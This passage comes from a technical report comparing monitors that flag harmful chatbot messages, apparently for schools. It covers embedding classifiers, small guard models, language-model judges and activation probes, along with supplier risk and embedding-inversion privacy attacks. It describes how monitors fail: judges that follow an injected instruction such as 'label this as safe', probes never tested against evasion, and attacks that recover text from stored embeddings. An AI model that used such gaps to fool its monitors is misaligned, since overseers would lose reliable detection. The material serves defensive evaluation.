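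In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built an even smaller guard, with 300 million parameters. GLiGuard takes the names of the possible labels as input along with the text, so it can check for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. Its average F1 was 87.7 on five sets of prompts and 82.7 on four sets of answers. The best averages among six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters were 89.4 and 84.1. On an A100 chip, GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds per text, while an eight-billion-parameter guard took more than 420.

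GLiGuard's average score on answers depends heavily on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it scored 14 points above the next-best guard. Without that dataset, its average would be 82.1, while the two best larger guards would average about 88.5. It also scored only 74.3 on answers to XSTest prompts, where the best guard scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute some of the XSTest errors to false alarms triggered by surface cues, and they list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem to fix.

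*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports higher averages for prompts, 90.9 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 for one with 4 billion. These averages cover seven benchmarks, and GLiGuard's includes only five of them, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

LeanGuard and GLiGuard are encoders of roughly the same size as a small embedding model, so an operator could run either with about the same compute as a local embedding monitor. Their main comparisons are with other guards, so it is unclear how a head on a strong frozen encoder would score on the same texts. A head is easier to change, because an operator can cover a new kind of harm by training another head on existing embeddings in seconds, without affecting the heads already in use.

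### General language models as judges

An operator can use a general language model as a judge by giving it a message and asking whether the message is harmful. This requires no training data, and the operator can change the policy by rewriting the instructions.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this approach for CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. They collected 990 prompts, split evenly between benign, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They had six general models classify the prompts as harmful or benign, and compared the results with those of five specialised products.

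In the scoring described in the team's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, half of the score depends on not flagging benign prompts, and the other half depends equally on catching direct harmful questions and catching jailbreaks. GPT-4 scored 0.926, and the best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, scored 0.820. The team concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training.

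GPT-4's lead over NeMo came mostly from fewer false alarms. Both caught about 86% to 87% of the direct harmful questions, but GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of benign prompts and NeMo flagged 18.9%. NeMo was running on GPT-3.5, so the comparison was partly between a newer general model and an older one.

The scores also make some weak products look better than they are. A product that never flagged anything would score 0.5. LLM Guard scored 0.700 although it caught almost none of the direct harmful questions, which it wasn't designed to detect. The low detection rate is visible in the paper's breakdown by type of harm but not in its main table, which appears to swap the two detection rates.

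A newer benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), only partly supports the bitter lesson. It tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 examples for each of 11 kinds of harm, including self-harm, and 300 benign prompts. The best specialised guards and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, with similarly low false positive rates. The specialised systems were typically about five times faster.

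General models still did better than the specialised detectors on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. But closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as the detectors. Paying for a stronger model may not improve detection, since Waibl and colleagues found that capability didn't predict detection within a model family, although newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms.

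The benchmark's prompt set leaves out borderline content, but a school's monitor will have to handle it, including many messages like the legitimate ones in Schwarz's matched pairs.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a cheap moderation model with 14 frontier models on toxicity, using 56 comments. The cheap model had an AUC of 0.83. The frontier models had AUCs from 0.84 to 0.905 and cost roughly 20 to 300 times as much. Only the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was significantly better than the cheap model, and the 95% interval for its lead in AUC runs from 0.002 to 0.161. With so few comments, the test could easily have missed real differences.

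GPT-5 also ranks near the top on *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which the rules change and one text can break several of them. The paper suggests that cheaper models can handle most routine traffic.

An operator can also host its own judge. In *Safety-Flag*'s comparison of general models, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had the highest macro F1, at 0.863, ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, which missed nearly a fifth of harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, tended to flag everything and scored 0.443, so an operator has to test the model it plans to use.

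Unlike a classifier head, a judge may refuse to answer. Mariaccia's team dropped the general Llama models for failing to answer the classification question more than half the time. A judge may also follow instructions contained in the message it is classifying, such as "label this as safe". An embedding head can misclassify such a message, but it can't follow the instruction.

The difference in price may matter little to a school. Suppose a frontier judge costs $5 per 1,000 messages and an embedding monitor costs a hundredth of that. A school with 50,000 messages a month would pay $250 for the judge or $2.50 for the embedding monitor. A company with 100 million messages a month would pay $500,000 or $5,000.

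It is still unclear how much less accurate an embedding monitor is than a current judge, because the Seoul study of psychiatric patients compared embeddings only with GPT-4o.

### Activation probes

For a company that runs its own chatbot, an activation probe is probably the monitor that requires the least extra computation, because the chatbot already computes the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested such probes at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people had written to attack an earlier safety system.

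One of their probes gives each token a score sₜ between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average:

aₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 aₜ₋₁.

The text's score is the highest value the running average reaches. If three consecutive tokens in a 400-token text score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the running average climbs to 0.45, 0.68 and then 0.79, while the plain average over all the tokens is below 0.01.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers of different sizes, using AUC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The running-average probe scored between two classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. A probe on the average activation scored lower than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

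Both probes had the same training, so the difference comes from how they combine the tokens at test time. This is strong evidence that dilution matters in long texts. An embedding monitor receives only one list of numbers per text, so it can't apply a running average. Splitting the text into pieces may recover some of the benefit.

Retraining only the main model's last layer worked even better, about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. The team didn't test any of these monitors against attackers specifically trying to evade them.

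*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. This is a broader target than harm, since it includes ordinary medical questions. The probes were trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from synthetic conversations and tested on six datasets from other sources. The best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models acting as monitors.

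AUC does not show how many high-stakes texts these monitors miss at low false positive rates. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 2% of conversations were high-stakes, about half of either monitor's alerts would be false. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the team removed "emergency".

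Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset noticeably improved the probes. With more examples, they outperformed the best prompted language model. A school could probably adapt a probe with a small number of its own messages.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. The estimate applies only when the activations are already available, and a school whose students use ChatGPT has no access to them. A new version of the chatbot would also require a new probe.

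The school could instead run a probe on a separate open model, but the probe couldn't detect anything present only in the chatbot's own activations. This may not matter much for finding harm in what a student wrote.

Most of the savings in computation disappear, though. Llama 3.3 70B has about 260 times as many parameters as EmbeddingGemma 2. McKenzie's probe uses activations from layer 31 of 80, so the school could stop running the model there, but it would still need roughly 100 times as much computation per token as with EmbeddingGemma 2. A smaller open model would narrow the gap.

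Some evidence suggests that using activations can be worth the extra work. On Schwarz's matched pairs, classifiers did better with activations than with MiniLM embeddings, although a current encoder might close much of that gap.

### Dependence on a supplier

An operator that uses a hosted encoder depends on the supplier even if it owns the classifier head. A new version of the encoder means retraining the head, and the supplier can raise its prices or withdraw the encoder.

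Google's Perspective API has scored the toxicity of online comments for free since 2017. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will end the service on December 31, 2026, and won't directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers adopted it because it was free, easy to use and already common, before anyone had shown that it measured toxicity well.

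Jigsaw also retrained the model while the service was running, without giving users a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the same prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from being labelled toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A school with a fixed threshold might have seen its alerts halve and concluded that students were behaving better.

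The review also cites evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 90 words), a limit its documentation didn't mention. A threat at the end of a long message would therefore have had no effect on the score.

Hartmann and colleagues see a similar risk in OpenAI's moderation service. It is free, and the model behind its single name, "omni-moderation-latest", can change. Openly available guard models avoid some of this risk, but their results depend on the policy prompt, so an operator has to record each version of the prompt as well as the model.

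An unannounced change to an encoder could do more damage than a change to a toxicity score. The new embeddings might have the same length but arrange texts differently, which would make the old head's weights meaningless. An operator can watch for this by storing the embeddings of 100 invented messages and embedding the same messages again every week. A clear drop in cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings means the encoder has changed.

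Moving to a new encoder is quick if the operator has kept its labelled texts. If LionGuard 2's training texts average 50 tokens, embedding them again would take about an hour and a half on one CPU. The operator would then have to retrain the head, set new thresholds and repeat the tests. An operator that had kept only the old embeddings couldn't move, because it would have no texts to give the new encoder.

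The replacement may also be less accurate. In GovTech's comparison, the next-best encoder on Singlish scored 24 points below OpenAI's. An operator can limit the risk by regularly testing a second head on a downloaded copy of an encoder, which no supplier can change or withdraw.

### Access to conversations

Every monitor in this section except a probe on the chatbot itself needs only text, but the text can be difficult to collect. A school can record conversations on accounts and devices it manages, or in a chatbot it provides. OpenAI can see what a student writes to ChatGPT from a personal phone, but the school can't, however accurate its monitor is.

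The operator also needs to know which parts of a conversation it is getting. If it receives only the student's messages, it can't check whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice. If it receives messages without their order or a conversation number, it can't build the windows needed to interpret short follow-up questions.

### What stored embeddings reveal

An attacker can sometimes turn an embedding back into text, so an operator that stores embeddings and deletes the messages does not fully protect students' privacy.

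Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used a method called vec2text to test whether an attacker could recover text from stolen embeddings. One model guesses the text from its embedding. A second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the text, up to five times. The attacker needs the embeddings and access to the same encoder, but not the original texts or the encoder's weights.

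The test used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "I've been having panic attacks before school and can't tell my mum". The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General prompts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
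| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| GTR-base, an older open encoder | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

The health-related prompts may have been easier because many follow common patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...". The prompts are chatbot instructions that contain words like "doctor" or "drug", not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or other personal details, and they didn't test longer texts or text-embedding-3-large, the encoder LionGuard 2 uses.

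The rates aren't an upper limit, because Elaasar and Lopes used only one attack with a modest search. They note that an earlier study recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest setting. Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which is within reach of a determined attacker.

Adding random noise to stored embeddings makes standard attacks less effective. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) studies attacks designed for noisy embeddings and warns that privacy risks remain. Noise may also make the monitor less accurate, so an operator would have to measure both effects.

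An attacker can learn something sensitive from an embedding without recovering the text. If the school's classifier head can detect signs of self-harm from an embedding, an attacker with the same embeddings can train a head to do it too. Removing all information about harm from the embeddings would make them useless to a harm monitor. The attacker could also try to train heads to detect a student's religion or sexuality.

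Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and deletion rules that match the sensitivity of the original text. The simplest way to follow this advice is to compute each embedding, score it and delete it. The school would then keep the scores, the flagged messages that staff need to review and a small, well-protected set of labelled texts for retraining. But it couldn't run an improved head on old conversations.

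### The options compared

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the monitors. The pilot figures are F1 scores on GovTech's own test and on RabakBench in Singlish.

| Monitor | Evidence of accuracy | Cost | Access needed | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on a hosted encoder | Tan and colleagues' pilot: 82.9 and 85.8 | A minute of CPU training, then a fee for each text | Text, which the encoder's provider also sees | High: the provider can change or withdraw the encoder |
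| Head on a downloaded encoder | Varies widely: F1 of 51.9 on Singlish with BGE-M3 | Low; can run on an ordinary computer | Text | Low after download |
| Large guard model, fine-tuned locally | Tan and colleagues' pilot: 82.1 and 89.8 | 16 hours of GPU training, then a GPU to run it | Text | Low after download |
| Small guard model | Zaratiana and colleagues: average F1 of 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on answers | 26 to 73 milliseconds per text on a GPU | Text | Low after download |
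| General language model as judge | Waibl and colleagues: the best caught 93% to 96% of clearly harmful content | Typically about five times slower than specialised systems; frontier models can be expensive | Text, which the provider also sees unless the operator hosts the model | High for a hosted model, low for a downloaded one |
| Probe on the chatbot itself | Cunningham and colleagues: between classifiers costing 2% and 9% as much as the chatbot | Almost nothing extra | The chatbot's activations | Total for a closed chatbot, since only its provider can run the probe |
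| Probe on a separate open model | McKenzie and colleagues: 43% of high-stakes texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | Running the open model on every text | Text | Low after download |
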